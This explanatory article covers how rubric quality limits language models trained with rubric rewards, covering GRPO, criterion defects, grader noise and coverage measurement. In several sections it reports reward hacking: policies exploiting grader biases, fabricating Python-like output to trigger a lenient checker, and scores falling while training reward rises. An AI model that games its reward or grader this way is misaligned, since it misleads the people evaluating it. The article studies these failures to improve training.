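# How rubric quality limits language models trained on rubric rewards

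## What is a rubric reward, and how could the rubric limit the policy?

A rubric reward is a score used to train language models on tasks whose answers no program can check. The rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, for judging answers to one particular prompt. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer. A language model called the grader decides which criteria the answer meets, and the weighted share of those criteria becomes the reward. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Language models now write most rubrics too, so the policy usually learns from a standard set by another model, and omissions or mistakes in that standard may limit what it learns.

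Reinforcement learning on language models works most reliably when answers can be checked mechanically, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or running a program's tests. Rewards based on such checks are hard to fool, but Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that the property that makes them reliable also limits them to tasks with clearly checkable outcomes. Most medical advice, scientific explanation and creative writing can't be checked this way. For such tasks, developers long relied on a reward model, a network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. It needs many comparisons, reduces every quality to a single number, and can reward incidental features such as length and formatting. Another option is to ask a strong language model for a score out of ten, but such judges tend to favor long answers and answers they generated.

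A rubric replaces one vague judgment with several narrow ones. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early demonstration of the method, shows that mechanically checking an answer against a known solution is equivalent to using a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1.

### From prompt to policy update

Training starts with a prompt and often a reference answer, written by an expert or a stronger model. The rubric writer, usually a language model, receives both and writes a list of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o to write rubrics for medical questions and o3-mini for scientific ones. They instructed the models to write 7 to 20 self-contained criteria and sort them into essential, important, optional and "pitfall", which covers common mistakes. Their policy, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, then answered each prompt sixteen times. GPT-4o-mini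 graded the answers, and the training algorithm used the grades to update the policy. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the same sequence across many systems and notes that it depends on a reliable rubric writer and a reliable grader.

In the basic version of the method, the rubric writer finishes before training begins, so the same rubric scores the policy's answers throughout training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, lists this among its limitations. The rubric writer stays outside the training loop and does not improve with the policy, and it can become the bottleneck when it under-specifies the evidence or reasoning an answer needs.

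The reward itself is simple arithmetic. Let $w_k$ be the weight of criterion $k$, and let $g_k$ be 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. Desirable properties have positive weights and faults have negative ones. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

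To score an answer, add up the weights of the desirable properties it has and the faults it avoids. Dividing this total by the sum of all the absolute weights keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The usual training algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of the older Proximal Policy Optimization that needs less memory. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of answers and converts the reward $r_i$ of each into an advantage. In the notation of *MDP-GRPO* (2026),

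$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_{\text{group}}}{\sigma_{\text{group}} + \epsilon}$$

where $\mu_{\text{group}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{group}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of each step, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model. An answer gains from GRPO by beating its siblings, however good or bad the whole group may be.

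### A worked example

The appendix of *Rubrics as Rewards* prints a complete medical rubric with seven criteria. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit (40 mEq/L) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 mEq. It then recommends starting with only about 150 mEq, because rapid full correction is risky.

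Suppose the policy gives the formula, the 150 mEq dose and the patient's data, and stops there.

| Criterion | Weight | Holds for this answer? | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies and applies the formula | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over 4 hours | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | No | 0 |
| Writes out the calculation step by step | 3 | No | 0 |
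| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | 2 | No | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Does not mention the risk of rapid overcorrection | −1 | Yes (a fault) | 0 |

The credits add up to 13 and the absolute weights to 23, so the reward is 13/23, or about 0.57.

This example illustrates the formula, but Gunjal and colleagues used different weights in training. In the variant that adds up criteria, they replaced the printed weights with one value per category (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, 0.9 for pitfalls) and phrased the pitfalls positively, as things to avoid. The same answer would then earn 2.7 out of 5.3, about 0.51. In the variant that did best overall, the grader read the whole list and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. Their general equation also differs slightly from the one above because it adds signed weights in both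 the numerator and the denominator. With the printed weights, the answer would score 12/21, again about 0.57, but a faultless answer would exceed full marks, at 22/21.

Graders could disagree even about this small rubric. The last criterion includes the condition "if only the full calculated bicarbonate amount is administered". The sample answer recommends the reduced dose, so a grader who reads the condition literally might decide that the fault does not apply and award 14/23.

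In a group of four that includes this answer, two answers score 13/23. A third scores 18/23 because it also explains why the first correction is partial (4 points) and, in doing so, mentions the danger of overcorrection (1 point). The fourth leaves out the dose and scores 8/23. The group mean is 13/23, so the first two answers get an advantage of zero, while the third gets about +1.4 and the fourth about −1.4. The policy moves toward justifying the partial correction and away from omitting the dose. If all four answers had omitted the justification, this group would not have pushed the policy toward supplying it.

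The formula yields 780 mEq, but the rubric requires 150 mEq, and the only support for the lower dose is the reference answer's appeal to safe clinical practice. If 150 mEq were wrong, the rubric would repeat the mistake in a criterion worth 5 of the 23 points. A correct answer could then earn at most 18/23, or 0.78, while an answer with the wrong dose could earn 1. GRPO would push the policy toward the wrong dose whenever both answers appeared in the same group. A better grader would not help, since it would only apply the faulty criterion more accurately. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reference affects the quality of the rubric.

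### Four meanings of "ceiling"

Researchers use "ceiling" and "bottleneck" for at least four different claims about how rubrics limit a model, and evidence for one claim often doesn't support another.

The narrowest way a rubric can limit the policy is by giving rewards that no longer separate answers. *RePO* (2025) notes that if every answer in a group receives the same reward, every advantage is zero and the optimization signal vanishes. A single criterion also drops out of the update if every sampled answer meets it (a saturated criterion) or none does (an unreachable one). Such a criterion adds the same amount to every reward in the group, so whatever its weight, it changes neither the differences from the mean nor the standard deviation. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as a "supervision ceiling effect", in which coarse criteria give similarly high scores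 to merely plausible answers and excellent ones. The problem may be temporary. *RuACT* (2026), which sorts criteria into these states from groups of eight answers, cautions that the labels reflect the current samples and not intrinsic properties of the policy.

A more worrying possibility is that true quality peaks and then falls while the reward keeps rising. The reward still separates answers, but it scores the worse ones higher. Detecting this requires a measure other than the training reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a weak grader, its HealthBench score peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the reward from the training grader kept rising. The weak grader is a more likely cause than the rubric, because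 with a stronger grader the HealthBench score rose to the end of the run.

"Ceiling" can also mean only that the final policy is worse than a better rubric would have made it. This can be true even if performance never stalls or falls during training, so showing it requires comparing two training runs. Li and colleagues did this with a 14-billion-parameter policy. They kept the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* but replaced the rubrics with ones from their own pipeline, and the HealthBench score after training rose from 47.7 to 62.1. The gap is large, but it doesn't establish a maximum, since a third rubric might do better still. It also doesn't isolate one cause, because the new pipeline had a different design and used newer, stronger models to write the rubrics, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

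The strongest claim is that a policy cannot become better than the model that wrote its rubrics. This does not follow from the other three claims. A model may know what a good answer should contain without reliably producing one. Li and colleagues report that their fully trained 14-billion-parameter policy scored 69.3 on HealthBench, against 67.2 for GPT-5. This makes it hard to argue that small policies can never overtake large models, at least on this benchmark. But HealthBench scores answers by rubric, which suits a policy trained on rubrics, so a lead there may not carry over to medical competence in general.

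There is a theoretical argument that some gap must always remain. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports a theorem by Gupta and colleagues that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, some true reward function has zero correlation with scores on those criteria. The theorem proves only that such a function exists, not that it resembles what people want in answers to a given prompt. It also applies most strongly to one fixed list used for all tasks, whereas the rubrics discussed here change with every prompt.

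### Limits that have other causes

A policy may stop improving, or get worse, even when the rubric is sound, because three other parts of the training process can cause similar problems. To attribute a limit to the rubric, an experimenter has to hold the rest of the process fixed.

Grader error is the problem most easily confused with a bad rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues say the grader has failed if it credits a criterion that stronger graders reject, and the rubric's design has failed if strong graders who apply it prefer answers that equally strong judges, working without it, rate as worse overall. Changing only the grader can make a large difference. In Li and colleagues' medical runs, which kept the same rubrics, the same 14-billion-parameter policy reached 60.3 on HealthBench with a 7-billion-parameter grader and 66.2 with the much larger gpt-oss-120B. Someone who saw only the first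 run might well have blamed the rubrics. Small grading mistakes can matter too, because GRPO works on differences within a group. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes tests in which a grader kept crediting an answer after the researchers had deleted the passage that earned the credit. Removing such a false award could change the sign of an advantage.

An inaccurate grader can also lead to gaps in the rubric. Li and colleagues left negative criteria out of their final rubrics because training with them gave a lower HealthBench score (63.2, compared with 66.2 without them). They attribute the lower score to graders' poor accuracy on negative criteria.

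Weak exploration is another possible explanation for a policy's limits. GRPO can reinforce only what the policy samples. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting circular problem, in which the policy needs good answers to learn from but can't produce them without abilities it has not yet acquired. If none of sixteen answers to the bicarbonate question explains the partial correction, the criterion for that explanation provides no learning signal, however correct and important it is. *RuACT* offers some evidence that the problem is often not the criterion itself. It gives the policy guidance during training on criteria it can't yet meet, and reports that the policy later meets more of them without help.

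Finally, the base model's capacity may limit the policy. Li and colleagues applied the same rubrics and method to base models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning alone, the two scored fairly close together on HealthBench, at 60.3 and 66.2, but far apart on the chat benchmark ArenaHard V2, at 29.9 and 65.6. The rubrics can hardly explain the second gap. Most experiments on rubric quality train policies of 3 to 32 billion parameters, so their results do not necessarily apply to the largest systems. A small policy may stop improving because of its own capacity, while a much larger one might learn all it can from a rubric that could still improve the small one.

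## How do missing, wrong and noisy criteria change what the policy learns?

GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so a defect in a rubric matters only if it changes their scores relative to each other. Suppose a good answer to a prompt meets four equally weighted criteria, A, B, C and D. The policy samples four answers. The first meets A, B and C, the second meets A, B and D, the third meets all four criteria, and the fourth meets only A. Assume for now that the grader never errs.

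### One group of answers, three rubrics

Each cell below holds an answer's reward and, in parentheses, its difference from the group mean.

| Answer meets | Full rubric | D omitted | D inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0.75 (+0.06) | 1.00 (+0.25) | 1.00 (+0.31) |
| ABD | 0.75 (+0.06) | 0.67 (−0.08) | 0.50 (−0.19) |
| ABCD | 1.00 (+0.31) | 1.00 (+0.25) | 0.75 (+0.06) |
| A | 0.25 (−0.44) | 0.33 (−0.42) | 0.50 (−0.19) |
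| Group mean | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

GRPO divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.27, 0.28 and 0.21 for the three rubrics. Under the full rubric, ABCD gets an advantage of 1.15 and ABC only 0.23, so the policy moves mainly toward the complete answer.

If the rubric omits D, the formula Gunjal and colleagues use divides by the total weight of the three remaining criteria, so ABC earns full marks. ABC now ties with ABCD at an advantage of 0.90, and the reward does not favor adding D to an otherwise identical answer. ABD falls below the mean because it lacks C and gets no credit for D.

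Even so, D may become more common, because in this group it happens to accompany B. Both answers with D also meet B, while only one of the two answers without D does, so the answers with D earn 0.83 on average and the others 0.67. The average advantage of the answers with D is still positive, though it drops from 0.69 under the full rubric to 0.30.

An inverted criterion credits answers that fail D, as a rubric that demanded the wrong bicarbonate dose would. ABC gets an advantage of 1.51, while the best answer, ABCD, gets only 0.30. ABD ties with A, although it meets two more of the genuine criteria. Answers with D have an average advantage of −0.30, so the policy learns to leave D out. It still learns B and C, so an overall quality score could rise while D disappears. Giving the inverted criterion a smaller weight narrows ABC's lead over ABCD, but only a weight of zero removes the lead.

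An underspecified criterion can have the same effect as a missing one. If D is worded so loosely that all four answers meet it, D is saturated, and the advantages are the same as if the rubric had left it out.

### Random grading errors

Now suppose that the rubric is sound and the grader makes random mistakes. It credits an unmet criterion with probability $a$ and rejects a met one with probability $b$. If $g$ is 1 when the answer really meets the criterion and 0 when it doesn't, the expected credit is

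$$a(1-g) + (1-b)g = a + (1-a-b)\,g$$

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove this relation for tasks in which the whole answer is either right or wrong. A rubric reward is a weighted average of such verdicts. If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every criterion, an answer that deserves the reward $R$ gets $a + (1-a-b)R$ on average. (Criteria with negative weights change the constant but not the factor in front of $R$.)

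With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, the four answers get expected rewards of 0.725, 0.725, 0.9 and 0.375. Their order stays the same, as it would whenever $a + b$ is less than 1. If $a + b$ were 1, all four rewards would be equal, and if it were greater than 1, the order would reverse.

A single grading is less reliable than the average. At these error rates, ABC outscores ABCD in about 8% of gradings and ties with it in another 29%. The errors also weaken the learning signal. They shrink the expected score differences by 30%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel the shrinkage if the standard deviation also fell by 30%. But random errors add variation, so it falls by only about 12%, and the typical advantage of ABCD drops from 1.15 to about 0.9.

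Actual graders appear to make far fewer errors than it would take to reverse the order. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders with the majority verdict of three stronger models. On medical rubrics, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%; gpt-oss-120B wrongly credited 4.8% and wrongly rejected 3.2%. These are shares of all verdicts, so we can't convert them into $a$ and $b$ without knowing how many criteria the answers truly met. If the answers met half of them, $1-a-b$ would be about 0.66 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.84 for gpt-oss-120B. For GPT-4o-mini on science rubrics, it would be lower, at about 0.52.

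Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow the effect of such noise through a whole training run. They write $J$ for $1-a-b$, a quantity that statisticians call Youden's index, and $p$ for the probability that the policy produces a bad answer to a prompt. In their simplified model of GRPO,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the noisy reward. If $J$ is positive, bad answers die out. If it is zero, training has no direction, and if it is negative, bad answers take over. Noise therefore decides how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, provided that $J$ stays above zero. The difference in speed can be large. Late in training the share of bad answers shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the grader never rejects a good answer, but only to $1/t$ if it sometimes does.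 When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, its accuracy switched from rising to falling as $J$ crossed zero.

### What the noise theory assumes

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of erroneous rewards and derives the same formula, assuming that errors depend only on whether the answer is correct, and not on the prompt or how the answer is written. The factor $J$ is exact for algorithms that only subtract the group mean. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds a further factor. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) is similarly affected by this division. Its correction for known noise rates is exact without the division and approximate for standard GRPO.

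A perfect endpoint also requires training without GRPO's usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. With the penalty, the policy settles at a mixture of good and bad answers that depends on $J$, so longer training may not close the gap. $J$ also doesn't capture everything about the noise. Gupta and Joshi report that in experiments by Rad and colleagues, the policy scored 20.8 with clean rewards. In two noisy runs with the same $J$ of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false credits. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of rewards were flipped, although a $J$ of 0.4 predicts only slower learning.

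Rubrics strain one further assumption, since graders find some criteria harder to judge than others. If criterion $k$ has its own error rates, the expected reward becomes

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\left[a_k + (1-a_k-b_k)\,g_k\right]}{\sum_k w_k}$$

and the effective weight of the criterion is $w_k(1-a_k-b_k)$. Uneven noise therefore changes what the rubric asks for. If the factor is 0.9 for A, B and C but 0.3 for D, the policy trains on a rubric in which D counts a third as much as the others, and ABC beats ABD on average even though they deserve the same reward.

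The rubric defects also fit on this scale. Omitting D gives it an effective weight of zero, and inverting it gives $a = b = 1$ and a factor of −1. In the example, the policy learns to stop satisfying D when D is inverted, even though the average factor across the four criteria is still 0.5. That average alone would suggest slower learning in the right direction.

### Why a wrong criterion does not average out

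Random grading errors largely cancel over many groups, because the grader may overrate ABC in one group and underrate it in the next. Errors from a wrong criterion don't cancel, because the same criterion is applied to every answer to its prompt. If D is inverted, ABC beats ABCD in every grading, compared with 8% of gradings when the errors are random.

The reward of answer $i$ can be split into $R_i + s_i + n_i$, where $R_i$ is the reward it deserves, $s_i$ is the error that the faulty rubric causes for an answer with those properties, and $n_i$ is the grader's random error. Subtracting the group mean removes only what all the answers share. Sampling sixteen answers instead of four, or grading each one several times and averaging, reduces the effect of $n_i$ but not of $s_i$. The wrong ranking is then estimated more precisely, and further passes through the data repeat the same error.

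*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random and systematic errors roughly as follows. The chance of a random error depends at most on whether the answer is correct, while the chance of a systematic error also depends on what the prompt or answer contains. The policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, so their rate may change during training, while the rate of random errors stays fixed.

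To compare random and systematic errors, Egashira and colleagues planted both in the checker while training models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where the correct answer is always known. Moderate random noise delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. One systematic error was to accept every answer that contained the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell to 0.6%, against 85.6% with a clean checker. When the checker instead accepted every answer containing "Certainly", the models opened with that word and then reasoned mostly correctly. Their accuracy stalled at 64.3%, because once every answer contained the word, every answer got full reward.

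Egashira and colleagues explain the contrast by conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. A frequent trigger with a negative average tends to cause collapse, because the checker rewards behavior that goes with wrong answers. A frequent trigger with a positive average tends to cause a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average mostly disappear before they do damage. In the four answers, "leaves out D" has a conditional advantage of −0.69 and already appears twice, so a criterion that rewards leaving D out belongs in the harmful class.

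The arithmetic experiments exaggerate the effect of one bad criterion in a rubric. In those experiments, a trigger word earned the full reward, whereas a wrong criterion in a rubric controls only its own share. Once all answers meet that criterion, it no longer affects which ones score higher, and the policy keeps learning from the other criteria. The plateau is therefore less of a concern for rubrics than the risk that the policy gives up something good to satisfy the bad criterion. Egashira and colleagues leave tests on rubric rewards to future work.

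They also found that wrongly rejecting good answers did much less harm than wrongly accepting bad ones, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. In that case, the Qwen model learned to reply in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. An overly strict criterion may therefore slow learning and produce odd habits without reversing what the policy learns, as long as the policy can find some form of answer that the criterion accepts. Otherwise, the policy learns nothing from that criterion.

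With rubrics, a noisy grader is harder to distinguish from a wrong criterion than the definitions suggest, because graders also make systematic errors. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the grader treated something unstated as stated, and in 29% it accepted an answer that only gave a related idea or covered a similar topic. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same.

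The weak grader's training reward also kept rising after the stronger judges' reward had leveled off. Random noise at fixed rates could not easily produce that pattern, because the expected training reward would then be a linear function of the true reward and would level off with it. But a policy can learn that meeting half of a two-part criterion is usually enough to earn credit. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which researchers planted eight such weaknesses, in the form of biases, in the grader of a rubric-trained policy. The policy exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 training steps, but never the other two.

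### Do errors in different rubrics cancel out?

Even if a wrong criterion never averages out within its own prompt, errors in other prompts' rubrics may partly cancel its effect on the policy's general habits, because the same policy learns from thousands of prompts. For example, one rubric may wrongly reward a long introduction and another may wrongly punish one. An error that all the rubrics share would keep shifting the policy in the same direction.

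The argument is statistically sound. If $n$ rubrics contain independent errors of similar size, the combined effect of those errors grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$, while the effect of a shared error grows with $n$. Over 10,000 prompts, independent errors would add up to about 100 times the effect of a single error, and a shared error to 10,000 times. The effect of correct lessons that recur across rubrics also grows with $n$, so it should outweigh the independent errors but not the shared one.

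No direct test on rubrics seems to exist, and the nearest evidence comes from mathematics and programming. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward and right answers did not. This is like inverting the entire rubric for 40% of prompts. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. It failed to learn when the rewards for half the questions were flipped, as one would expect if the correct and flipped rewards canceled out. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, so rewarding most questions correctly is not always enough for a model to learn.

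Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye found that on programming tasks, flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation score within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping those of only 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that GRPO scores each answer relative to the others in its group. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct. Flipping all their rewards leaves them equal, so every advantage stays at zero. Flipping one gives that answer an advantage of −1.73 and the others +0.58, although none is better than the rest. An error that is constant within a prompt is therefore not always worse than a random one, and it can be fairly harmless if other prompts contradict it.

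Errors that point the same way on every prompt look more dangerous. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues let the checker accept wrong sums within a certain distance of the right answer on either side, and accuracy plateaued. Accepting wrong sums on only one side halved the false acceptances but made the policy worse, especially for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, apparently because the errors no longer balanced and pushed it toward consistent over- or underestimation. Adding some correct supervision did not reliably help against a shared error. When the trigger caused collapse, using a perfect checker on one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took one step in two.

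Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself tended to give, so the errors varied by question but followed the model's tendencies. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average drop in score across five mathematics benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. A correction designed for random noise did not help, even when it used the true noise rates. These drops are not directly comparable with those from flipped rewards, because a wrong reference answer rewards one particular mistake, while a flipped reward rewards every mistake.

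This evidence supports the cancellation argument for habits that many prompts share, but it gives weaker support for facts. If the rubric for the bicarbonate question demands the wrong dose, the policy is unlikely to unlearn that dose from correct criteria about fractures or fevers. Also, one model often writes all the rubrics for a training set, so anything it habitually overlooks is likely to be missing from many of them.

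### When does an omission do harm?

The effect of omitting a quality from the rubric depends on how that quality varies with the listed ones. In the original four answers, D accompanied B, so omitting D from the rubric only slowed its spread. Suppose instead that the answers meet AB, ABD, A and AD. Without D in the rubric, they earn 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.33. Answers with D earn the same on average as answers without it, so the update neither encourages nor discourages D.

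Now suppose that each answer has room for only three of the four qualities, so the possible answers meet ABC, ABD, ACD or BCD. Under the full rubric, each scores 0.75. Without the criterion for D, ABC scores 1 and the other three score 0.67. The policy therefore learns to avoid D, even though no criterion penalizes it, because D takes up room that a listed quality could use.

Economists first studied this problem in employment contracts. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers with several tasks neglect those that are hard to measure. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on another harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. A quality the rubric omits is at risk when it is a substitute for the listed ones. Brevity is a likely example, since meeting more criteria usually takes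 more words.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the most pessimistic account of missing criteria. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them, and a shared resource limit forces trade-offs among them all. If the optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. The person's total loss can grow without bound if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and pushing any attribute to an extreme eventually makes the outcome impossible or undesirable.

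In one of their examples, a person's utility is the sum of four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. If the objective includes only two of the attributes and none can go below zero, optimizing it raises those two to about 7.1 each and makes the other two fall to zero, which lowers utility to about 14.1.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reaches a milder conclusion because the model keeps some of its original weight on qualities that nobody scores. The model divides a fixed budget of effort among all the qualities, and a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the evaluation drives its behavior. A scored quality has the effective weight $\lambda r + (1-\lambda)w$, where $w$ is its true importance and $r$ is its weight in the evaluation, while an unscored quality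 has only $(1-\lambda)w$. Wang and Huang conclude that unscored qualities always get too little effort.

This doesn't have to cause a large loss. Suppose A, B, C and D are equally important, quality grows with the square root of effort, $\lambda$ is one half and the evaluation leaves out only D. D's share of effort then drops from 25% to about 8%, but total quality falls by only 3% because the other three improve. Even if the model optimized only for the evaluation and put no effort into D, total quality would fall by 13%. The loss matters more when D is something like patient safety, which better formatting can't make up for.

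Both arguments assume that qualities compete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell impose a common resource limit, and in the model behind Wang and Huang's main result, each quality depends only on the effort spent on it. A language model's answers don't always fit these assumptions. A policy that learns to show its calculations step by step may make fewer arithmetic mistakes even if no criterion in the rubric covers the arithmetic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also identify cases in which an incomplete objective is safe. If the omitted attributes stay fixed, every gain on the listed ones is a real gain. If they can change, small improvements in the objective still help, provided that it lists the attributes that matter most per unit of resource and the machine wastes no resources.

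This second result holds only near the starting point, and a similar concern about optimizing too far predates rubrics. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton derived scaling laws for what happens when a policy optimizes a learned reward model. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes their work as a study of increasing optimization pressure on proxy objectives. Gupta and Joshi summarize the lesson as follows: the policy eventually over-optimizes the learned proxy.

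The same omission may therefore be harmless early in training and harmful later. A weak policy that mostly produces answers like A can improve on everything at once, so D may rise along with B and C. Once its answers are about as long and detailed as is useful, the policy can improve further on the listed criteria only by getting worse at something else, and getting worse at D doesn't lower its reward.

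## How can a rubric's coverage and correctness be measured?

An omitted criterion is hard to notice during training because the reward can keep rising even when the rubric leaves out something important. To find omissions, researchers need a standard other than the rubric. They can use an expert's own list of criteria, an expert's opinion of each criterion in the rubric, pairs of answers in which the better one is already known, or bad answers designed to score well.

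| Measure | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Matching against expert criteria | An expert's list for the same prompt | Anything the expert also left out |
| Expert acceptance of single criteria | A verdict on each criterion | Omissions |
| Preference accuracy | Answer pairs with a known winner | Defects that don't affect those pairs |
| Stress tests | An attacker and a reliable way to recognize bad answers | Weaknesses the attacker doesn't find |

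### Matching a rubric to an expert's list

Coverage is the share of an expert's criteria that a rubric contains. Correctness is the share of the rubric's own criteria that a competent expert would accept. Suppose an expert lists 10 criteria for a good answer to a prompt, and a model writes a rubric with 7. Five of the model's criteria match the expert's, one is valid but not on the expert's list, and one is wrong. The rubric's coverage is then 5/10, and its correctness is 6/7.

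$$\text{coverage} = \frac{5}{10} = 50\% \qquad\qquad \text{correctness} = \frac{5+1}{7} \approx 86\%$$

High correctness doesn't imply high coverage, or vice versa. If the model had written only one criterion, and it matched one of the expert's, correctness would be 100% and coverage 10%.

Simple counting treats all the expert's criteria as equally important. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating rubrics, gives critical, major and minor criteria weights of 5, 3 and 1. If the expert considers three of the ten criteria critical, three major and four minor, the weights add up to 28. Two rubrics that each match five criteria can then have different weighted coverage. A rubric that matches the three critical criteria and two major ones gets 21/28, or 75%, while one that matches the four minor criteria and one major one gets 7/28, or 25%.

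The rubric's weights matter when measuring correctness, because they determine how much of the reward depends on a wrong criterion. If a rubric has six valid criteria with a total weight of 10 and one wrong criterion with a weight of 5, a third of the reward depends on the wrong one, even though 86% of the criteria are valid.

Coverage also depends on the length of the expert's list, which is partly a matter of convention. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, uses exactly 30 criteria per case, after a pilot in which most cases needed between 28 and 32. The writing tips in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) call for everything a perfect response would contain but state that there is "no golden standard" for the number of criteria. In the example, an expert who left out the minor criteria would have listed only six, and the rubric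 that matched five of them would have 83% coverage.

### How much do model-written rubrics cover?

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how many human-written criteria five automatic methods recovered. It contains 1,147 prompts on general chat, coding, science, instruction following and safety. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote criteria without seeing any answers, and a senior reviewer merged the lists, keeping what both supported. The automatic methods matched between 26% and 54% of the resulting criteria. The best method, CheckEval, starts from general criteria written by people, which probably helped.

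Between 54% and 76% of the criteria these methods generated matched nothing on the human list. Zhang and colleagues call this share the hallucination rate, but an unmatched criterion isn't necessarily wrong. In the example above, the rate would be 2/7, or 29%, although only one criterion is invalid. Short human lists also raise the rate. Most had four to six entries, while the longest automatic rubrics averaged about 15 criteria. With a list of six, at least nine of 15 valid criteria would be unmatched, unless several matched the same entry.

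Ratings of individual criteria also suggest that correctness was higher than the matching figures imply. Zhang and colleagues rated how necessary each criterion was for the instruction, and 17.9% of the model-written criteria got the lowest rating, compared with 10.1% of the human-written ones. However, models wrote more criteria that were both strict and unnecessary, such as requiring a particular software library that the user had not mentioned.

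A coverage of 54% would be easier to interpret if we knew how much of one expert's list a second expert would write independently. If it were 90%, the models would be far behind human agreement, but if it were 60%, they would be close to it. The merged list doesn't show such disagreements, and it can also leave out a good criterion that only one annotator noticed.

Expert rubrics have defects too. Tkachenko and colleagues excluded one professional benchmark's chemistry questions from their tests because the expert criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. They also found that the expert-written answers in the medical benchmark HealthBench don't score highly on its physician-written criteria. Either those answers are incomplete or the criteria require more than an expert normally provides.

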